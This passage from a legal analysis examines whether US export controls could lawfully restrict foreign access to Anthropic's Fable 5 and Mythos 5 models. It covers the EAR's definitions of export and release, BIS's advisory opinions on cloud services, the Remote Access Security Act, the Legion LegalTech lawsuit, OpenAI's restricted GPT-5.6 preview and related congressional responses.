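That argument supports controlling certain answers, but it is a weak reason to treat the whole model as technology. An engineer who knows how to design a missile is not an item subject to the EAR, although the drawings she sends abroad may be. Most of what Fable 5 writes, such as recipes and translated emails, has nothing to do with controlled equipment. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick named the models but did not mention their answers.

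Customers who use a model over the internet may also receive neither technology nor software. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of running the model or the capability. If customers receive only a service, the letter covers them only if BIS can treat remote access as an export, which is a separate dispute.

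### The exclusion for published material

Published technology and software are generally not subject to the EAR, so BIS cannot use a notification clause to control them. Harvard Law Review suggests this exclusion gave Anthropic a "plausible out" because Fable 5 was widely available.

Under section 734.7, reproduced in eCFR's *Published*, technology or software counts as published only if someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", so wide availability alone is not enough. The section's examples include library collections, posts on public websites, and subscriptions that anyone can buy.

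Fable 5 resembles the last of these in that anyone in a supported country could subscribe to it, but the exclusion is unlikely to cover it. Its subscribers receive answers and never have a copy of the model, whereas a subscriber to a scientific journal receives the articles and can pass them on. Anthropic also kept the weights secret and banned use of its products in China. Mythos 5 is even less likely to qualify because it was never public.

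By contrast, anyone can download and share the weights of an open-weight model. Section 734.7 has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that machines can use to make firearms, but none for AI models. A letter would therefore usually not cover weights that a developer publishes without restrictions.

Whether a model's answer counts as published information depends on its content. An answer that repeats a public manual contains published information. But Khawam and Schnabel point out that a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and that sending an answer to one user does not make it available to the public. The user could post the answer online later, but by then Anthropic would already have sent it abroad.

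### Plausible, novel or doubtful

Some legal commentators wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June and had to guess which clause Lutnick had used. Just Security assumed that the letter concerned weapons of mass destruction, but it was still right that "is informed" letters were a familiar tool and that this one was broader than earlier ones.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote on 15 June that the government had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". The most useful part of his analysis separates the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model, which the law treats differently. He thought the government would have to justify a ban on all foreign access as a preventive measure, needed because Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough. The case therefore depends on disputed facts, and Anthropic's later tests, in which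 weaker models matched the results in Amazon's report, count against the government. But Rozenshtein was judging export controls in general, and did not yet know that Lutnick had relied on a clause limited to military intelligence.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless (2026) goes further and calls the government's case "persuasive". Loveless argues that the controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the exports first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a good reason for BIS to have a power that works quickly. But Loveless doesn't identify a provision that grants such a power over every foreign person, and neither of the provisions Lutnick cited clearly does.

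With the text of the letter available, Harvard Law Review called its legal basis "novel and uncertain". The essay's strongest argument is that the clause does not match the letter's worldwide scope. Its argument about published material is weaker. The essay also questions whether BIS could have used the control list, because it mistakenly assumes that BIS rescinded the entry for model weights in May 2025.

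The Cato Institute sees "significant doubts" about whether export controls were meant to cover AI models. It relies on a remark by Khawam and Schnabel that the existing rules are "ill-suited" to AI systems. But they were describing how badly the rules work for AI, not whether the rules cover it, and in the same article they conclude that the rules do apply to a model's answers.

The customer makes a similar mistake in the lawsuit. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the customer argues that no existing classification covers access to cloud-hosted models. Section 744.22(b) doesn't depend on classification, though the argument would be a good answer to a charge of violating the control list. The customer's better argument is that Lutnick exceeded the clause's limits.

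BIS could have avoided some of these problems by publishing a control. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. In January 2020 BIS used it for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite images. Such a control would not have needed a finding about military intelligence, but it would have applied to every developer with a similar model. BIS would also have had to define which models the control covered, and in June 2026 the government had not published criteria for doing so.

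## Whether using a model over the internet is an export

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license only for exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If chatting with Fable 5 from Toronto involves no export, Lutnick's letter did not apply to a subscriber there, even if he was right about everything else. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes him as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover the "mere usage" of a model.

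Lutnick may not have said outright in his letter that using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review quotes the letter's phrases "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and "release of the model" to foreigners, neither of which mentions use. But Mayer Brown reads the letter as treating access through an API as a release, and Lutnick's next letter supports that reading. On 26 June he exempted certain partners so that they could use Mythos 5. Partners who reached the model only over the internet would not have needed an exemption if such use did not count as an export.

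### What passes between the user and the company

Suppose the subscriber in Toronto pastes a clause from a contract into the Fable 5 app and asks for a French translation. The app sends her text to a server, which runs it through the model's weights, generates a reply one token at a time and sends the reply back. She never sees the weights, the model's architecture or its source code. The reply might take up two kilobytes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a billion times as much, and they stay on the server.

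Rozenshtein identifies three things a control could target: the weights, particular answers, and any use of the running model. The definitions in the EAR apply differently to each.

### Weights, answers and use under the definitions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines "export" in section 734.13 and "release" in section 734.15. Exports include transmissions out of the United States and deemed exports, which can involve technology or source code but not object code. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person orally or in writing.

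Weights fit these definitions easily. Emailing a copy to Toronto transmits an item out of the country. Copying them to a data center in Ireland may also be an export, although BIS exempts unclassified technology if its end-to-end encryption meets BIS standards and the company does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Giving the file to a foreign engineer inside the United States is a deemed export if the weights count as technology, and they are more likely to count as technology than as object code.

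A chat is a written exchange and its answers cross the border, so whether an answer is an export depends on its content. Under a note in section 734.3, information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. The French contract clause is outside that definition, so BIS could not require a license for that text by letter or by published rule.

Using the running model is the hard case because no part of the model reaches the user. The government could argue that prompting a model counts as inspecting it. Section 734.15 covers "visual or other inspection", and BIS has explained that "other" includes hearing and touch.

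But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that created the current definition, makes this argument difficult. BIS wrote that an inspection must actually reveal technology or source code. Briefly seeing a machine is not necessarily enough, and a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Some commenters wanted the definition to say this more explicitly, but BIS thought its intent was already clear. Someone could learn a lot about how Fable 5 behaves from a thousand conversations with it, but those conversations would not reveal the model's weights.

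### BIS's three opinions on cloud services

Companies can ask BIS how the EAR apply to their plans, and BIS publishes some of its replies as advisory opinions. Three of these opinions concern cloud services.

The first company sold computing power over the internet. Its customers stored data or ran programs on its machines, and it could not see what they were running. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered its five questions on 13 January 2009:

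- **Is the service subject to the EAR?** No, because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. If it also sends software or manuals that are not public, those can be exports.
- **Do the controls on US persons' activities in section 744.6 apply?** Yes. The provider needs a license if it knows that its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.
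- **Is the provider the exporter when a customer sends results abroad?** No, because the customer gets the main benefit.
- **Do the limits on who may use certain exported computers apply?** Not where the provider cannot tell which machine a customer is using.
- **Must the provider ask customers their nationality?** No.

For 17 years, BIS had told cloud companies that they did not have to collect the information that Anthropic lacked in June 2026.

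The answer about section 744.6 also suggests that Lutnick could have cited that section's own notification clause, 744.6(c), instead. That clause covers services, so he would not have had to show that using Fable 5 is an export. But it would not have helped him justify cutting off Toronto, because it too concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries.

The January 2011 opinion dealt with a cloud provider whose foreign network administrators might see controlled technology that customers had stored on its servers. BIS replied that the provider was not an exporter and so could not be making a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objects that someone who gives a foreign national controlled technology makes a deemed export whether or not they are an exporter in the ordinary sense. That seems right, because section 734.13 requires only a release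 or transfer to a foreign person. In any case, the opinion does not help Anthropic with engineers who handle Fable 5's weights, because the weights are the company's own technology and not a customer's.

The opinion of November 2014 comes closest to Anthropic's situation. A company asked whether the 2009 opinion covered an online store whose customers used applications on a server instead of downloading them, and whether foreign government agencies could use certain restricted encryption software that way without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered yes to both in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). It reasoned that the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported and there is no basis for requiring a license. DeButts (2014), an export lawyer, concluded that cloud companies could give foreign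 customers access to controlled software as long as it stayed on the server.

BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context". National Law Review warned companies about this at the time. It also warned them about services that load part of their software into the memory of the user's computer, which counts as sending the software. Fable 5's subscribers may download an app, but it does not contain the model.

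The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still included all three opinions in its *Advisory Opinions* list in August 2026, two months after the letter. The opinions are good evidence of how BIS understood its rules, but they do not settle the matter. Each answers one company's question on the facts that company gave. Under section 734.3(d), nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the EAR.

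The facts also differ. The 2009 provider rented out machines and could not see what its customers did with them, whereas Anthropic supplies the model that writes the answer. The 2014 opinion describes users who got their own data back in processed form, but Fable 5 can give users information they never had. These differences matter for the answers but much less for the model, which stays on a server as the storefront's applications did. Even in the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS placed no new restrictions on use through apps and APIs.

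### The arguments for treating access as an export

BIS considered remote use of software in 2014 and found no export of software, because the definitions depend on what someone sends or reveals, not on how much the user benefits. The simplest argument for calling it an export is that using a program remotely is as good as having it. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreigner who runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server just as if it were on their own hard drive. On this view, a hacker with access to Fable 5 can do as much damage as one with a copy. That is a good reason for Congress to want a control on access.

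The case Loveless makes for acting first and settling the technical dispute later assumes that there was a deemed export to stop.

A stronger argument is that some of the model's answers are themselves technology. Anthropic plainly sends those answers to the user, so the government would not have to show that anyone had released the model. The exploit that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers fits the definitions even better if it was source code, because the definitions explicitly include source code. Giving it to a foreign researcher in Seattle could have been a deemed export.

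Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick did not mention answers, and that answers the model has not yet written are at most "potential access". The second point is weaker, because license requirements normally apply to future exports. The 2022 letter to Nvidia, for example, covered chips the company had not yet designed. The main difficulty is that few of Fable 5's answers contain anything subject to the EAR.

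Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was trying to control the models' offensive output, not claiming authority over AI models in general. This reading would be easier to defend. But under it, Anthropic could have complied by blocking the dangerous answers and leaving its foreign customers connected, which is roughly how the dispute ended.

Another argument relies on distillation, in which a developer sends a model a very large number of prompts and trains a new model on the answers. The new model has its own weights, but it can learn to do much of what the original does. The government could argue that a company that lets foreigners query its model is gradually transferring the model to them. Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way. Hoefer notes that distillation was reportedly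 one of officials' concerns about the suspected China-linked group, though that account came from a single source.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code. BIS does not treat giving someone object code in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can work backward, slowly and imperfectly, to something like the source code. The chance of distillation should likewise not make a chat with Fable 5 a release. The comparison works only inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export of software. For the subscriber in Toronto, the better reply is that Anthropic has not sent her any code from the model.

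Distillation also takes far more prompts than ordinary customers send. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would need 137 years to ask a million. Limits on heavy use would address the danger more directly than a license requirement for every foreigner. In the 2016 rule, BIS wrote that a person who uses a password to take technology out of a database causes the release. The company that put it there is responsible only in cases such as when it conspired with that person or knew what they would do. By the same reasoning, a developer that secretly distilled Fable 5 would be responsible for any release, and Anthropic would not.

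A rule that BIS added in December 2024 gives the government another argument. Under section 734.19(b), a software key that lets someone use a program needs the same authorization as the program. If BIS later imposes a license requirement on the program, new keys need a license too. Developers who build products on Fable 5 use an API key, a code that identifies their account and lets them use the model. But BIS seems to have had in mind customers who already have the software and need a key to run or renew it, since it refers to the "initial export" of the software and its key. An API key only gives access to an account on Anthropic's computers. The rule also covers software and hardware but not technology, so the government would have to classify the model as software. If the rule covered every cloud login, BIS would have reversed its 2014 opinion without mentioning it and then left the opinion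 on its website.

Commerce might also cite the Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, which already cover certain cloud-based services. But those sanctions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate many kinds of dealings with foreigners besides exports. ECRA defines an export in nearly the same terms as the EAR do, so Commerce cannot simply adopt Treasury's approach.

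### The Remote Access Security Act

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the *Remote Access Security Act* in April 2025 to give BIS this power. The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce could then require licenses for such access and penalize violations. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed about any regulations it planned.

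The bill would also extend section 4813(a)(15), the ECRA provision on telling people individually that they need a license, to remote access. If it became law, a Commerce Secretary would have a much firmer legal basis for sending a letter much like the one to Anthropic, though BIS would probably have to update the EAR first. The Secretary would not need to find a link to military intelligence or a listed country.

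The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0, and the full House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Lawler said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Most speakers worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips. Representative Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, also mentioned remote access to tools for offensive cyber operations, which is close to what officials later feared from Fable 5. He described the bill as aimed at users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but its definition covers any foreign person.

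Critics of the Anthropic letter see the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power Lutnick used. Mayer Brown argues that Congress would not need to authorize control of remote access if BIS could already control it. Rozenshtein makes the same point and notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American software online.

The vote alone is fairly weak evidence. Courts usually give little weight to an unenacted bill when they interpret an older law, and legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power that may already exist. Representative Amo, the Rhode Island Democrat who led the debate for his party, said only that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. The critics' case is stronger when they combine the vote with the advisory opinions, because BIS itself had published the same view of its authority since 2009.

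The Senate sent the House bill to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, where it remained in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. That month, Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding the text to the annual defense bill. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from the advocacy group FDD Action, still called remote access a loophole on 25 June, nearly two weeks after Lutnick acted as though it were already closed. BIS did not need the bill for its November 2026 rule on rented computing power, because that rule requires a license for the chips, not the rental.

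### An engineer, a subscriber and an American in Rome

Suppose an Indian engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa copies Fable 5's weights to another machine to find out why the model is running slowly. If the weights are technology, Anthropic has made a deemed export to India, which required a license under the June letter. If she had instead had permission to open the file but never opened it, she would have had only potential access, and there would have been no release. When she uses Fable 5 through the ordinary app, she is in the same position as a customer.

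When the Canadian subscriber in Toronto receives her contract clause in French, she receives nothing subject to the EAR. Later she asks Fable 5 to check some code, and it writes a working exploit. That source code has left the United States, so Anthropic has probably exported it to Canada. However, Lutnick's letter required a license for the models and did not mention code that they write. If she moved to Chicago on a work visa, the clause would still be outside the EAR, but giving her the exploit would be a deemed export to Canada.

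The third user is a US citizen living in Rome. She is not a foreign person, so nothing Anthropic sends her can be a deemed export. It can still be an ordinary export, because section 734.13 covers transmissions out of the country regardless of who receives them. BIS exempts transfers of technology and software between Americans when both are in the United States or both are in the same foreign country, but not when one is in San Francisco and the other is in Rome. If Anthropic sent her the weights, or if Fable 5 wrote her an exploit, that would be an export to Italy.

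But if she only uses the model, the government cannot argue that Anthropic has released it to a foreign person, through distillation or in any other way. The government would have to argue that Anthropic had sent Fable 5 to Italy while the model was still on a server in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would not help its case, because the act covers only access by foreign persons.

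## Responses from industry, Congress and an Anthropic customer

The cybersecurity specialists who objected to Lutnick's letter that weekend argued that he had taken a good tool away from people who defend computer systems and had done little to stop attackers. They did not argue about what counts as an export.

### The security specialists' open letter

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led a group that published an open letter asking the administration to reverse the restriction. The letter had more than 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and more than 100 a day later (Ortutay, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*, 2026). The signatories included the chief executives of the security firms Sophos and Luta Security, the computer scientist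 Paul Vixie and a security researcher at Nvidia.

The signatories accepted that Anthropic's Mythos models are "quite good" at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks, but wrote that they are "not uniquely good at these tasks". They said that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi could do what had alarmed the White House, and many of them regularly used other models for security audits. About two weeks later, Anthropic published tests with much the same result. The signatories' account gives those findings some outside support, although it was based more on professional experience than on a controlled comparison.

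Stamos told Axios that officials had apparently worried about Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", which shows that someone can exploit a flaw. Attackers can use one as a blueprint, and defenders can use it to work out how to protect the system. He said only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn proofs of concept into complete attacks that run without human help. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run on, and ask it for every security bug.

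That is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 but a weaker one for releasing Mythos 5, which Lutnick had restricted in the same letter. Two of the signatories' other points are also in some tension. If other models are about as good as Fable 5, defenders could switch to them and lose little, but if Fable 5 is so much better that defenders would miss it, attackers would benefit from it too.

The signatories could reply that attackers already had what they needed. They said Chinese models were "only months behind the best American models" and thought China's government probably had better private ones. Stamos described a race to fix bugs that he said the Chinese were already using and stockpiling. On this view, withholding Fable 5 delays the fixes but barely slows attackers. This argument depends on defenders fixing flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, which is hard to establish for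 any model.

The UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models for safety when Anthropic switched them off, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The signatories also wanted the government to commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks in future. Less than two weeks later, officials used private talks to intervene in the release of another model.

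### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

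OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June with around 20 companies. It held back all three versions of the model, including the cheapest, Luna, and the flagship, Sol. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI's own results partly support that comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, while producing about a third as much text. When OpenAI tested Sol on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working exploit on its own. Stamos had used roughly that ability to distinguish Fable 5 from the Mythos models.

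Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each participating company, and that OpenAI had not expected anything so strict. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were participating. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", and that it was going along because this seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

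The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, then ran more tests, and the department approved the launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the news on 7 July. OpenAI opened the model to the public two days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026).

The preview lasted 13 days, about two-thirds as long as the public went without Fable 5. It also excluded most Americans. An export license requirement cannot do that directly, because serving an American in the United States is not an export. Officials did not have to cite a statute or make a finding about foreign military intelligence to get the preview.

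### The June executive order

Both companies went through a review that President Trump had set up only weeks earlier, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Officials had argued for weeks before the signing about how restrictive and mandatory the order should be. Under the order, developers may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before release, and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, as HSF Kramer explains. The administration had until August to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models".

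The government was therefore reviewing models in June under a procedure it had not yet defined. OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with officials for about a month when the limited release began, so the additional testing brought the total time well past 30 days.

HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary, because a developer that stays out of it risks sudden export controls. The timing of OpenAI's decision fits that view, since OpenAI accepted the limits two weeks after Anthropic shut down Fable 5, while that model was still unavailable to the public. However, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, so fear of a letter cannot explain all of its cooperation.

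Anthropic's case is also an odd example of what happens to companies that refuse a review, because Anthropic had let the government test its models before release and still received a letter. If David Sacks is right that Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5, other developers had more reason to fear refusing a later request from officials than skipping the review.

The public knows little about how the reviews work. A nonprofit ethics watchdog later sued the administration for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

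### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, uses Anthropic's models to build drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, naming Lutnick among the defendants. Anthropic was not a party. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, Legion's software developers include Canadians who work from Canada, and they lost access to Fable 5 when Anthropic switched it off.

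Legion's Canadian developers put it in a better position to sue than most American customers, because they were foreign persons outside the United States, the group Lutnick had named. If a company with only American staff had sued, the government could have replied that Lutnick never restricted its employees and that Anthropic chose to shut the model off for everyone. TechRadar reported that Legion also argued that Anthropic "took no independent action" against it and had complied only under threat of enforcement.

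Legion claimed that the directive exceeded three laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026):

- ECRA, partly on the ground that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Lutnick had not cited this sanctions law, so the claim probably relied on its exemption for informational materials.
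- The Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts can set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. This was probably the hardest claim to win, because ECRA exempts most of BIS's export-control work from it.

Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and to issue a preliminary injunction, which would stop the government from enforcing the directive while the case went on. To get an injunction, a plaintiff has to show, among other things, that it is likely to suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. To meet that test, Legion's complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that AI moves so fast that a company can never recover the competitive position it loses during a suspension.

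Legion's claim that the harm was existential is hard to accept. Legion described Fable 5 as integral to building and running its platform, but the model had been public for only three days before the shutdown. Any competitor that used Fable 5 lost it the same night, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Legion's complaint about uncertainty is more convincing, because the company had no warning and could not know how long the shutdown would last.

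Lutnick withdrew the license requirement seven days after Legion sued, which left the court with no directive to set aside. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane also published *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, the analysis that faulted Lutnick for setting no criteria for bringing the controls back. That criticism is accurate, although the firm represented Legion in the case.

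HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating may get a company out of export controls faster than suing. That advice suits developers better than their customers, because Anthropic could offer the government a new classifier, early access to future models and computing power for testing, while Legion had nothing comparable to offer. The firm recommends that companies in Legion's position check their supplier contracts and plan for the sudden loss of a model. The firm also noticed that Anthropic had updated its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the letter. With that information, Anthropic might be able to keep serving Americans if Commerce sent another letter.

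### Twelve questions from Congress

Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, two from each party: the Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. They asked for a reply by 26 June and offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary. Their twelve questions covered six subjects:

- Legal authority (questions 1 and 2). Which laws and regulations was Commerce relying on, and had it followed the process for identifying an emerging technology?
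- Evidence (3 and 4). What facts supported the finding about military intelligence, and who had carried out the technical evaluations?
- Other models (5). Did only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the worrying capability, and had Commerce tested every model against the same standard?
- Dealings with Anthropic (6 and 7). When did officials first raise their concerns, and did they explain them and give the company a chance to fix the problem?
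- Restoring access (8 to 11). What criteria would Commerce use to withdraw the requirement, revise it or grant a license, how long would that take, and who would decide?
- Other developers (12). Had Commerce sent similar letters to anyone else, or did it plan to, and would it write a general rule?

Bloomberg had answered much of the first question two days earlier by publishing Lutnick's letter. The fifth question was probably the most awkward for Commerce. If Kimi could produce the same results as Fable 5, either Kimi posed the same unacceptable risk or the results were not the real reason for the letter. BIS could do little about Kimi because a Chinese company had developed it.

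On 26 June, the day the members wanted their reply, Lutnick exempted the American partners that used Mythos 5. He partly answered the questions about restoring access in his withdrawal letter four days later, where he listed what Anthropic had promised in return. But another developer could not have used the letter to work out whether its own model would need a license.

### Kessler's testimony in July

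Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, took questions on some of the same subjects on 14 July while testifying to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about his agency's budget. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, asked him about the report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House about the models. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, according to S&P Global.

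He pointed to BIS's risk evaluation and to CAISI as the office that assesses models, and also said that the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models". That statement is about frontier models in general and does not establish whether CAISI had examined Amazon's technique before Lutnick sent the letter, which the four members had wanted to know.

Kessler also described the restrictions as a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Asked whether the administration would issue public rules for the industry, he replied, "I think that's going to happen." But when Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, suggested that Congress examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more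 regulation "equates to more national security".

BIS was requesting $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. At the time of the hearing, its last addition to the Entity List dated from October 2025. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, BIS had not gone that long without adding anyone since 2008. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The gap in Entity List additions is consistent with his complaint, although trade negotiations with China may explain much of it.

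Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic for cooperating and asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

The order does not require developers to take part, so Kessler was telling Congress that BIS could use its export powers against those that stayed out. Those powers are narrower than he made them sound. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS issue a notice because of a risk involving foreign military intelligence, and a company's refusal to join a voluntary review is not evidence of such a risk. A letter based only on that refusal would, in principle, be easy to challenge. But the developer would have to obey it on receipt, and might have to switch its model off for everyone long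 before a judge reviewed it.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would give the government an explicit power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of frontier models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

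Of the three proposals, the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, is the closest to a licensing system, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has revised her FRONTIER Act, which would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

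Any of these proposals would let the regulator act because a model was dangerous, without having to connect the model to the GRU or argue that a chat with a customer in Toronto is an export. The Remote Access Security Act would instead keep the power within export controls and extend it only to foreign persons' use of a model, so the government would still have to rely on requests like the one to OpenAI to keep a model from Americans.

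Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it soon, BIS would have only its existing powers, including "is informed" letters, for much of that time.

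## How the letters differ from published rules

BIS can issue both letters and published rules without notice and comment, the usual US procedure in which an agency proposes a rule and considers public comments before the rule takes effect. Replacing the letters with rules would therefore not guarantee the public a say in advance. Critics of the letters often ask for notice and comment. Spencer Fane, for example, wants a lasting process for AI policy that includes it.

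### The exemption from notice and comment

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how most federal agencies make rules and how courts review their decisions. ECRA exempts nearly everything BIS does under the statute from both sets of requirements. The exemption, in section 4821(a) of the U.S. Code's export control provisions, covers "the functions exercised under this subchapter", whether BIS publishes a rule or writes to one company.

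The export law before ECRA had much the same exemption. However, its equivalent section, *Administrative procedure and judicial review* in the U.S. Code, also stated that Congress intended BIS to issue new controls first as proposals, "to the extent practicable", so that the public could comment. Section 4821 contains no such statement. ECRA does require a comment period when the government identifies an emerging technology under section 4817, but not for most other controls.

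BIS uses the exemption routinely. In September 2025 it published the Affiliates Rule, which extended some of its restrictions on listed companies to firms they own. That November, after a trade truce with China, it suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS published the extension on 9 November 2026, the day the first suspension was due to end, and wrote that it had not considered the public comments on the original rule.

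The Bureau of Industry and Security sometimes asks for comments before issuing a rule, as it did in July 2024 for its proposed controls on military and intelligence end users.

### What a letter skips

Anyone can read a rule that BIS publishes, but a letter stays private unless the recipient or a journalist discloses it. A published rule also usually has to define the controlled item in general terms, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in ECCN 4E091. Any developer could compare its own model with that threshold, whereas Lutnick only had to name two Anthropic products.

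The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews rules that it considers significant, and other departments can raise objections during that review. Letters do not go through this review, and neither do some published rules. For example, BIS's extension of the Affiliates Rule suspension counted as "not significant".

Companies can also comment after BIS issues an interim final rule. BIS accepted comments on the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). A company that receives a letter can complain to BIS privately, but its customers and competitors may not know there is a letter to comment on.

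Congress also learns less about letters. Section 4821(c) requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and to explain why. A letter does not amend the EAR, so this duty does not apply.

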